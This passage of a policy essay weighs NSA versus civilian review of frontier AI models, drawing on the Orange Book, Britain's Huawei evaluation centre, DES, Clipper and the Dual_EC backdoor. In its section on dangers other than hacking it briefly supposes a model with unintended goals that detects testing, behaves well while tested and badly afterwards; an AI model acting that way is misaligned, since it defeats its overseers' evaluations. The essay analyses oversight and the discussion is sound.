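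But a clearance is only a permission, which the government can also give to a civilian tester. Testing AI models also takes specialist skill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs that it had found with Mythos Preview and other models. Uren recounts that Mozilla's engineers stressed the importance of the "harness", the software around a model that steers its work and filters out false alarms. With a good harness, even the older Opus 4.6 had found an impressive number of complex flaws. An excellent hacker who tested a model with a poor harness could therefore badly underestimate it.

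CAISI had a head start on this kind of work, which it began in 2024. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. The intelligence agencies had relied on the companies' guidance when they examined earlier models, but they seem to have been catching up.

Outsiders can judge CAISI's competence from its published evaluations. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 the following month, so any such order either did not last or allowed exceptions.

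The NSA's benchmark gives outsiders much less information. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects that nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its errors. Even very good testers can accidentally set a task that is too easy, or count a lucky guess as a success. The federation suggests that the Pentagon appoint some of its federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Outside organisations run these centres under long-term government contracts, and many of their staff have security clearances, so they could check the tests without making them public.

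### Warning developers about spies

A different kind of argument concerns counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. On 8 December the NSA told Axios that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people". The agency was answering reports that it was slowing the technology down, so it had an interest in emphasising the protection it offers. But the threat is plausible. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models especially tempt China because they are likely to be better at programming, research and acting on their own than any model on sale. A thief could use one to improve military systems or to attack American infrastructure.

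An NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency would share what it knew about states targeting AI so that the leading companies could disrupt the activity. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one (Manufacturing Business Technology, *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*). *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the three agencies named six companies based in China.

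A developer can see suspicious questions from thousands of accounts but may not be able to tell who is behind them. An intelligence agency sometimes can, and it may learn of a plan to bribe an employee or break into a data centre before the company does.

None of this requires the agency to examine a model. The NSA can warn Alder that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers without knowing Heron's test scores. Other officials can give warnings too. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has promised that the administration will alert American AI companies to foreign attempts to copy their models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the June directive on partnerships with the industry also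 requires national security agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them, and gives the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a part in those partnerships.

Testing and counterintelligence help each other in one way. If testers discover that Heron is unusually dangerous, Alder should guard it more closely, and an agency that knows both the result and who is likely to try to steal the model can give better advice. But a civilian tester could pass the same result to the agency. And if the review requires Alder to hand over a copy of Heron, thieves could target that copy too.

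### Dangers other than hacking

Hacking is only one of the worries about frontier models. Companies also test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and Uren points out that this is not really the NSA's field. Much of the government's biological expertise is in its health agencies, and the Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. An NSA analyst may know which foreign laboratory is working on a pathogen without knowing whether a model's instructions for growing it would work.

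This does little harm as long as the review covers only hacking, as the order's benchmark does. But the August framework reportedly covers other national security risks. If officials start to include models for their capabilities in biology, the argument from expertise will no longer support giving the decision to the NSA's director.

Agencies also have no obvious advantage in judging whether a model is pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. A hacking test has a fairly clear result, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't. But a model with unintended goals might detect that it is being tested, behave well during the test and behave badly afterwards. Counterintelligence officers look for people with hidden loyalties, but they work largely from a suspect's contacts, money and past, and a model has little of that kind to investigate.

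The NSA's AI centre defines its task as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Its explanation of that phrase is about attacks, theft and damage rather than unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) set out a plan for the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and CAISI to improve their testing of whether models are reliable and stay under control. Apollo Research itself tests models for deception, so its advice is not neutral evidence that officials lack the skill. Still, no intelligence agency has shown publicly that it can do this kind of testing better than the developers and independent researchers who specialise in it.

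### Advising without leading

Uren concludes that intelligence agencies should obviously take part in assessing models, but should not "own" the assessment, because AI affects too many other things. CAISI's 2025 mandate already provided for something like this. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the civilian centre was to identify dangers in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and to develop and run evaluations with the intelligence community and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST still describes the centre, under its new name, as the industry's main government contact for testing. The NSA can take part in this kind of joint work, as it did in October 2026 when it published guidance with the centre and CISA on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems.

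A serious objection is that the NSA might advise that Heron would greatly help a foreign service but be unable to reveal how it knows. A civilian official would then have to either accept the advice or overrule evidence that the official has not seen. If officials accept such advice, the agency in effect leads the review. But if they are free to overrule it, officials whose department also exists to promote American business could dismiss a real warning.

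Clearances would solve part of this problem by letting a few civilian officials see the evidence. The agency could also give the others its conclusion without revealing its sources. In the Heron example, the civilian testers need the foreign service's success rate and a rough idea of the overlap, not the names of its tools or an account of how the NSA found them. Sometimes even the conclusion would be too sensitive to share, because a single figure could reveal that the NSA had got inside the service. In those cases, the agency might have to make the judgement itself. The order assigns the NSA director a much broader group, all models with advanced hacking skills.

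## Testing commercial products: the Orange Book and the Huawei centre

The NSA began testing commercial computers for security in the 1980s. The armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, but ordinary operating systems could not reliably keep secret files from users who weren't cleared to see them. In 1981 the agency's director took charge of computer security for the Defense Department, and the NSA set up what became the National Computer Security Center. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that the official behind the plan for the centre considered putting it in the civilian standards body now called NIST, but the Pentagon chose the NSA. Lipner helped review the centre's criteria and later worked on security at Microsoft.

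*New vistas on info-system security* describes the late-1980 bargain behind the scheme. Companies would pay to develop secure operating systems, and the government would test them for free. Companies could then sell the government any product that passed, without further checks.

### Grades from D to A1

The centre graded products against the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover. The book came out in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as an official standard. Each grade required a set of security features and a level of assurance, meaning evidence that the features worked as intended.

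The descriptions below simplify those in the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1996). The last column totals Lipner's yearly figures, which count some products more than once because the NSA evaluated several versions of them.

| Grade | What the system needed | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the grade for systems that missed all the others | Not counted |
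| C1 | Ways for users to protect their files from each other | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each user did | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on data, with access rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | Those rules throughout the system, a formal model of them, and attention to hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A tamperproof security core, small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
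| A1 | The features of B3, plus mathematical proofs about the design | 4 |

The most important step was from C2 to B1. On a C2 system, the owner of a secret file can let anyone read it. A B1 system compares the file's label with the reader's clearance and refuses access if the clearance is too low, even if the owner has given permission.

The NSA expected vendors to start at C2 and move quickly up to B2 and beyond. Few did, because hardly anyone wanted to buy systems at the higher grades. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required government bodies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations later rose to a peak of 17 in 1994, but mostly at the lower grades.

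### What a vendor submitted

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), a guide for vendors, sets out the procedure. A company first declared any foreign interests in its business. It then sent four copies of a proposal, with a financial report, a technical description, the grade it sought and evidence that customers would want the product. If the centre accepted the proposal, its staff spent the next phase mainly reading design documents and did little work on the machine itself. They gave the vendor a confidential report with a provisional grade.

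Before the formal evaluation could begin, the vendor had to finish the product, and the release under test "must not undergo any additional development". The evaluators studied the hardware, software and manuals, reviewed the vendor's test results and ran their own tests, in some cases trying to break in. The centre then published a report and added the product to a public list, which the vendor could use in its advertising. The guide warned buyers that testing could not guarantee that a product had no flaws.

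People still argued about the criteria after they were published. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1. People at the time said this was because RACF did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the machine down too much, although a rival product had done it and received a C2 rating.

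Other disputes were about what the words meant. Evaluators and vendors argued on an online forum, where one entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write design documents that only the evaluators needed. Still, IBM could read the requirement that RACF had failed, whereas Alder Labs, the invented company whose model Heron goes through the American review, would not know which tasks the NSA had set.

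### Why the grades went out of date

The evaluations were slow. Lipner's figures show only 20 completed from 1984 to 1990, or about three a year. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called the process "very time consuming" and also objected to its timing. The formal stage began only when a product was ready to sell, so every month of testing either delayed the sale or left customers to buy an ungraded product.

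A vendor with competitors could hardly stop work during an evaluation, so its programmers would start on the next version while the evaluators examined the frozen one. By the time the grade arrived, customers might already be buying something else. Strictly, the grade applied only to the listed combination of hardware and software. The NSA tried to solve this with a "Ratings Maintenance Phase", in which trained employees of the vendor supervised changes to the product and certified that the changes had not weakened its security. This was much quicker than a new evaluation, but it relied on trusting the vendor, and at first the NSA allowed it only for grades up to B1.

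Networking made the problem worse. When the National Research Council's committee wrote its report, none of the graded computers had been tested with network software, although many buyers were going to connect them to networks. On some machines, installing that software would formally cancel the grade and add untested code that was critical to security.

The committee proposed instead that products have their designs independently reviewed, launch promptly, and then be improved based on reports of problems in use. It accepted that the first customers would get less protection and that cautious ones would wait. This trade-off is fair for an operating system, because most of the risk falls on the people who choose to buy it. It is harder to defend for a model that is good at hacking, because attackers could use the model against a hospital that never bought it.

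The NSA's scheme was open only to American vendors. European countries set up their own, and companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, an international standard called the Common Criteria replaced the American and European schemes. The NSA and NIST had already begun to hand evaluations at the lower grades over to accredited private laboratories, which charged the vendor a fee. NIST now lists the Orange Book "for historical purposes ONLY".

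Lipner thinks the scheme did more harm than good. Researchers who looked for flaws in the late 1990s found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American successor to the NSA's programme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth the cost. Lipner still credits the Orange Book with making vendors pay attention to security, and most big vendors got a C2 grade for their operating systems. He leaves open whether they would have added the same features anyway.

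### Testers on Huawei's payroll

Britain's scheme dealt with a single company, Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied much of the equipment in British telephone and broadband networks. The government worried about depending on the company. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which employed the testers and paid for their work.

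From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. Ciaran Martin, who ran the National Cyber Security Centre and sat on GCHQ's board, chaired it for most of that time, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) reprints the terms of reference, under which the members worked by consensus but GCHQ made the final decision if they disagreed.

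The obvious worry was that Huawei would lean on its own employees. The agreement guarded against this in several ways:

- The testers needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017, after they had started work under supervision.
- GCHQ led the appointment of the centre's senior managers and reviewed the staff's technical competence every year.
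- Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year, at the government's expense. It found no major problems.

The arrangement seems to have worked, because testers on Huawei's payroll produced some of the most damaging public evidence about its products. But the auditors examined only the centre's independence from Huawei, not from GCHQ. The centre normally sent its findings to the National Cyber Security Centre, the network operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while British networks protected themselves. This happened in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). In the meantime, GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign networks, knew about a flaw that Huawei could not yet repair. Nothing in the board's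 account suggests that GCHQ exploited it.

### Was the tested code the running code?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, which the equipment runs but people can hardly read. Huawei sent its source code to Banbury, where the testers searched it for flaws. But their results would apply to British networks only if the binaries in those networks were compiled from the same code.

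Testers check by compiling the source code again and comparing the result with the binary that customers received. The board called this "binary equivalence". The two files need not be identical, but the testers must be able to account for every difference.

The first obstacle was that the testers didn't have all the code, because Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only part of it for them. The company had sent everything again by December 2017, and every package contained more code than before.

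The second was that Huawei could not reliably repeat its builds. It used out-of-date tools, some of which could produce different results from the same source code, and its build machines were cluttered with leftovers from earlier work. The National Cyber Security Centre and the testers asked Huawei to analyse the problem in four products. By mid-2018 the engineers had made the build of one product repeatable, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software the networks lacked.

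The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in its *Annual Report 2019* that it still could not be confident that the tested source code matched the running binaries. By the end of 2019 the testers had matched eight builds, each as a special project. Four British operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the testers had to examine five sets of code for what was supposedly one product. A match showed only that the testers had read the right code, not that the code was good.

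### What the board published

The Banbury team, with fewer than 45 staff, completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. It completed 81 in the last two years, more than the Orange Book scheme did in fifteen. The evaluations are not equivalent, but the Banbury team had the advantage of working full-time on one company's products and building its own tools for them.

In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" that the country had dealt with the risks. In 2019 it described the engineering problems behind this judgement much more fully, reporting several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues from the previous year's tests.

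Its most detailed example was the software for a 4G base station. An early version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases. A later version had only six copies, but it still seemed to contain code open to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The software also used unsafe functions for handling memory and text, which Huawei's own rules told programmers to avoid. In one family of functions, the testers found that 22 percent of calls were to unsafe versions. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, and the board suspected that some of them were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

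The National Cyber Security Centre blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not think that the Chinese state had caused them. They left openings that any capable attacker could use. Huawei (2019) responded that the board had confirmed there were no "backdoors", secret ways in that a manufacturer leaves on purpose. This overstated the board's finding, which was only that the defects it found did not look deliberate. The testers could not rule out undiscovered backdoors, because they could not match most of the code to the running equipment.

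### From finding a fault to fixing it

In 2010 British officials first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its code and tools. In 2016 the testers wrote a report on the continuing problems, and Huawei rejected it. By 2019 the board had concluded that the testers were right and that the same problems existed across the company's product lines.

Huawei was slow to fix problems even when it accepted a finding. Many of its products used an old operating system that would lose normal support long before the products wore out. Repairs in the networks took 18 months to start, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. In late 2018 the company twice failed to present a credible plan for fixing the 4G base station. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board called this a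 budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

The operators could also install Huawei products despite problems that the testers had reported. One did so, expecting to upgrade the product later, and had still not upgraded it when the board wrote its 2018 report. The board could advise but not ban. The National Cyber Security Centre could direct Huawei to make repairs in an extreme case, and did so once in 2019. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major one in the process.

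In 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. The board had "no input into those decisions", according to the foreword to its report that September. The testers' findings may have had an indirect influence, since the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote the technical analysis for the decisions and its chief executive chaired the board. But the NCSC had known about the defects for years, and in the 2020 report it still called testing and oversight the best way to manage the risk.

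American sanctions are a more likely explanation for the timing. The United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, and the company began replacing American components. The testers expected the redesigned products to take more work to examine, which might limit how many of them British networks could use. The foreword also says officials were putting a lot of effort into analysing the sanctions. Huawei's poor engineering probably made the decision easier to defend, but it had not led to removal in 2018 or 2019. The board continued its work after the decision and published its seventh annual report in 2021.

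### A month with a model that keeps changing

Officials with 30 days to examine a model have a great advantage over the Orange Book evaluators because much of the work can run automatically. Once they have built a set of hacking tasks, they can probably run it on Heron within days and reuse it on the next version. A month may be plenty for that, but it is a short time to investigate a surprising result or to find out whether a low score is due to the model or to badly designed test software. The Banbury team's speed suggests that permanent staff who already knew Alder's earlier models would help.

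Matching the tested version to the released one is also easier in one respect. A model's parameters are numbers, and a computer can use them to calculate a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers do. Alder could let officials record Heron's fingerprint during the test and compare it with the released model's. However, customers normally use a model through the company's servers, so an inspector would need access to those servers to check which version was running.

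The product also includes Heron's instructions, filters and tools, which Alder can change without changing the parameters. Better tools can make the same model much better at finding flaws. In the Ratings Maintenance Phase, an operating system vendor could list the changed lines of code and explain why they were harmless. Alder could not do this after training Heron further, so officials would have to test the model again. A workable scheme therefore needs a rule about which changes require a new test, and Executive Order 14409 has none.

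Both older schemes published more than the American review does. The NSA published its criteria and its final reports. The British board published its full assessment, with no confidential annex, and described the flaws in enough detail to support its conclusions without explaining how to attack a particular network. Officials have good reason to keep some hacking tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. But officials could still publish a model's overall result or the general method of the test.

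If the officials find a problem with Heron, they will have much less time to get it fixed than the British had with Huawei. They also have less to offer the developer. A computer company wanted a C2 grade because it helped to sell machines to the government, whereas the label "covered frontier model" brings Alder no obvious benefit. The government could make its own purchases depend on how developers respond to test results. Even that might not be enough. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how computer companies built their products.

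## Shaping encryption standards: DES, the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG

Standards gave the NSA more influence over commercial products than testing did. NIST sets the encryption standards that federal agencies must follow for unclassified data, and companies around the world have built those standards into their products. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on these standards.

### The Data Encryption Standard

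In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, began looking for a way to encrypt sensitive but unclassified data. Few people outside the military and intelligence services knew much about encryption, so the bureau asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. A first call for algorithms in 1973 produced nothing suitable. IBM answered the second call with an algorithm from a family it had developed mainly for financial customers, and that algorithm became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a later history of the project, calls it the world's most widely used encryption algorithm.

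An encryption key is a secret string of binary digits, or bits, and anyone who has it can read the message. DES splits each 64 bits of a message into two halves, then processes them in 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with bits of the key, runs the result through eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, and uses the output to change the other half. Each table takes six bits and returns four.

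Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the tables are the only nonlinear part of the system. Without them, every bit of the encrypted message would be a sum of message bits and key bits, and an attacker could solve for the key with basic algebra. Whoever chooses the tables could therefore weaken the whole system.

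The bureau published the complete algorithm in 1975, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had put a trapdoor in them, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. They also objected that the 56-bit key was too short, since Lucifer, the IBM algorithm on which DES was based, had used 128 bits.

Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence looked into the charges in late 1977. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. It also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, and that IBM had made all the important decisions. The full study was classified, so the critics could not check these conclusions.

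### Trying 2^56 keys

A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, which is 72,057,594,037,927,936, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker can try them one after another, and on average will find the right one halfway through. The time this takes depends on how fast the attacker's machine is:

| Machine | Keys per second | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau's own computers, 1976 | About 134,000 | 17,000 years |
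| Tens of thousands of computers on the internet, January 1998 | 19 billion | 44 days |
| A purpose-built machine, July 1998 | 89 billion | 9.4 days |

The first speed is implied by the bureau's estimate of 17,000 years. Most of those who discussed the question at a 1976 workshop thought that a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to complete the search. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish in a day.

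The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine in under a year for less than $250,000. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours. It was a little lucky to have tried only about a quarter of the keys, based on figures from Richard Clayton of Cambridge University. The month before, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, a senior Justice Department official had denied that the FBI could crack DES.

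Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a machine of the same speed would have needed more than six years for a 64-bit key and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key. The critics had therefore been right from the start that the key length was a weakness.

Experts still disagree about whether there was a good reason for DES's 56-bit key. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes the views of several outside experts on NIST's history with the NSA. Steven Lipner, who had also helped review the Orange Book, thought the short key had made DES easier to build into the chips of the 1970s. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, knew of no technical reason for it and pointed out that a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. Lipner was comparing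 56 bits with Lucifer's 128, while Felten was comparing it with the 64 bits he believed IBM had first proposed for DES. Chip size might explain most of the cut without explaining the last eight bits.

NIST's history also defends DES on the grounds that its designers knew users could run it three times on the same data, for an effective key of 112 or 168 bits. The bureau did not stress this in its public replies, but users who ran DES three times were safe from the 1998 machine.

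### An attack that only the designers knew

The critics were wrong about the tables. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new attack on DES and similar systems. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way and then tracks how that difference changes through the rounds of encryption.

This works because combining both messages with the same key does not change the difference between them. DES combines bits with a rule called XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they don't. For example, the strings 1010 and 0110 differ in the first two places. Combining each with the key 0011 gives 1001 and 0101, which still differ in only those places. The attacker can therefore study how the tables change differences without knowing the key. If a table usually turns one particular difference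 into another, the attacker can predict how the difference will change over many rounds and use the successful predictions to work out the key.

IBM had chosen the tables to prevent this. For any given difference between two inputs to a table, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and IBM required that no more than eight of them produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction therefore has at most a one in four chance of being right at each table. Other rules forced the differences to spread to more tables in later rounds. If the attacker has to be right at 20 tables, and the chances are roughly independent, the odds of success are worse than one in a trillion.

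*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, described an attack that was faster than trying every key on versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the full cipher. They later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but it required the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which nobody could realistically arrange.

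IBM's team had known about the attack since at least 1974. Coppersmith wrote that they kept it secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing the reasons for the tables would have given up an American advantage by revealing a technique that worked against many other ciphers. IBM's full explanation became public only in 1994, 17 years after DES became a standard.

The NSA's share of the credit is harder to establish. Felten credits the agency with improving the tables. The Senate staff found only indirect help, and Coppersmith presents the tables as IBM's work, with technical advice from the agency. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, told one of the public workshops that he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about, which suggests that someone had told him about it.

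Even on the least generous reading, the NSA understood the attack and approved tables that resisted it, when it could have approved weaker ones. It also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if the agency thought other countries could break it. Lipner adds that anyone who knew the secret attack would have found the original Lucifer considerably weaker than a 56-bit system should be, despite its 128-bit key. American banks may therefore have been safer with the version the NSA influenced than with the one the critics preferred.

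The result also suited the NSA. The tables protected against clever codebreaking, and the key was short enough that an organisation with a very large budget might one day try every possible key. Felten thinks the key length may be an early sign of the agency's mixed motives. No public document proves that the NSA planned it this way.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the government announced a chip, known as Clipper, and was open about its purpose of giving the government access to encrypted calls. AT&T had designed a portable device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Before selling it widely, the company switched to a version that used the Clipper chip, which was sealed and ran a classified algorithm. Lipner, who worked in the industry at the time, described the plan in his report for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

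The government would keep a key to every device, split between two agencies, one of which was NIST, so that neither could listen in alone. If a court ordered a wiretap, the agencies would together give the police the key for that device. For example, if the key were 1010, one agency could hold the random string 0110 and the other could hold 1100. Combining the two strings with XOR gives 1010, but either string alone reveals nothing about the key. Supporters called this escrowed encryption.

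Clipper's keys had 80 bits, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. A machine as fast as EFF's would have needed more than 400,000 years to try them all. If the secret algorithm was sound, Clipper gave callers much better protection than DES against criminals and foreign spies.

The NSA and FBI promoted the Clipper chip as strong encryption that still allowed lawful wiretaps, but most of the industry and some members of Congress opposed it. Customers had to trust the government to guard both halves of each chip's key and to release them only under a court order. They also had to trust the algorithm, because NIST's published standard left out the technical details cryptographers needed to check whether the chip had a second, undeclared means of access.

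The plan also had commercial problems. It appealed to manufacturers partly because the government let them export Clipper devices with few restrictions, unlike devices that used DES. But foreign customers had the most to fear from a telephone whose calls American agencies could decrypt, and they had alternatives. By the end of 1997, 281 foreign products and 466 American ones used DES, according to a count that EFF cited. By the early 2000s, escrowed encryption had disappeared.

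Companies had also rejected an NSA design for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST made the design a standard, but it could not be used to send encryption keys securely, which was what customers most wanted. Lipner and other vendors suspected that the NSA had designed it that way to slow the spread of encryption. Almost all of them used a rival method, RSA, instead, and the decision was easy because they could see what the government's design lacked.

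### Two points on a curve

Dual_EC_DRBG, usually shortened to Dual_EC, is a random number generator. Encryption depends on such generators to produce keys. A generator starts with a small amount of real randomness and stretches it into a long stream of numbers. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate both the next output and the next state. Some outputs travel unencrypted over the internet, and others become secret keys. An attacker who can work out the state from a visible output can therefore calculate the keys that follow.

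Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by 4 means adding up four copies of it. Computers can multiply a point by an enormous number very quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to do the reverse and find out what number someone multiplied by. If the current state is *s*, then, leaving out some details, Dual_EC does this:

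- Output: *s* × Q
- Next state: *s* × P

Now suppose that whoever chose the points picked a secret number *d* and made P equal to *d* × Q. That person sees the output *s* × Q and multiplies it by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

This is the next state. The attacker never needed to find *s*.

The same method can be shown with ordinary numbers. Suppose Q is 5 and *d* is 7, so that P is 35, and the state is 4. The generator outputs 4 × 5 = 20 and moves to state 4 × 35 = 140. The attacker multiplies the output, 20, by 7 and also gets 140. Anyone could find *d* here by dividing 35 by 5, but the equivalent division on the curve is impractical, so only the person who chose *d* knows it.

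The real generator outputs only one coordinate of the point, with 16 bits left off. The attacker has to try at most 2^16 (65,536) possibilities to recover the missing bits, far fewer than the 2^56 possible DES keys.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment that they and others carried out on commercial software. They did not know the *d* behind the standard points, if there is one, so they replaced the points with their own. A cluster of 16 processors recovered the state of one product from RSA Security, an American software company, in under three seconds, and that of another in at most about an hour. The experiment proves that anyone who knows *d* can break real connections, but not that the NSA knows it.

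### Warnings before and after publication

The NSA supplied Dual_EC, including its points, and NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four approved generators. The published document listed two NIST employees as its authors and gave no source for the points.

John Kelsey, one of those authors, had asked about Q in October 2004. A colleague on the drafting committee, who worked for a private company, replied that Q was in essence the public half of a secret key. The committee could have generated Q in a way that made such a secret key much harder to obtain, but the colleague wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the committee about the possible back door. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices already using them to qualify for government certification.

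In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands found a separate flaw. The output was not quite random. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more bits of each output. That would also have closed the back door by leaving an attacker far too many possibilities to try. Felten writes that NIST left the flaw in at the NSA's urging.

In August 2007, Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave a public warning at a cryptography conference, where they showed how whoever had generated the points could predict the output. In November the security expert Bruce Schneier advised readers of Wired not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

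The standard had changed in another odd way that March. The 2006 version let users mix in fresh data, such as the time, between requests for random numbers, which often defeated the back door. The revision added a calculation that made the attack work again. Its official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a simpler and faster change would have done that without helping an attacker.

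On 5 September 2013, three news organisations reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. In December, Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default generator in one of the company's products.

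Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, had expected everyone else to avoid something so slow and ugly, and had been happy for others to choose their own points. But NIST certified only products that used the NSA's points. The reported payment is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the agency expected others to avoid Dual_EC.

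The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published *d*. Felten considers a trapdoor "highly likely". Lipner saw no clear sign in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the generator, but NIST's files were unlikely to contain evidence of the NSA's intentions.

### What NIST changed

NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC in September 2013. The following April, it dropped the algorithm from a draft of its recommendations, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (Techdirt, *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations*, 2014). The final version, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), came out in June 2015 without it.

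The outside experts blamed NIST for deferring to the NSA. It did so partly because nobody on its staff specialised in elliptic curves. Kelsey had left notes in an early draft admitting that he was out of his depth and asking whether "one of the NSA guys" could check the section. Felten reports that a NIST official later said NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

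In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) set out NIST's new rules. NIST would name any NSA employees who helped write a standard, put the agency's algorithms through public review, and answer every formal comment in public. It would also hire more cryptographers and keep better records. Kelsey did not think these changes would be enough to prevent another Dual_EC unless NIST also changed its culture and gained more in-house expertise.

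The advisory committee wanted NIST to keep seeking the NSA's advice but to be able to judge it and reject it when necessary. It also recommended open competitions, such as the one NIST had already held to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES. Cryptographers submitted 21 designs, and NIST picked five finalists for the public to study and attack.

### Telling advice from sabotage

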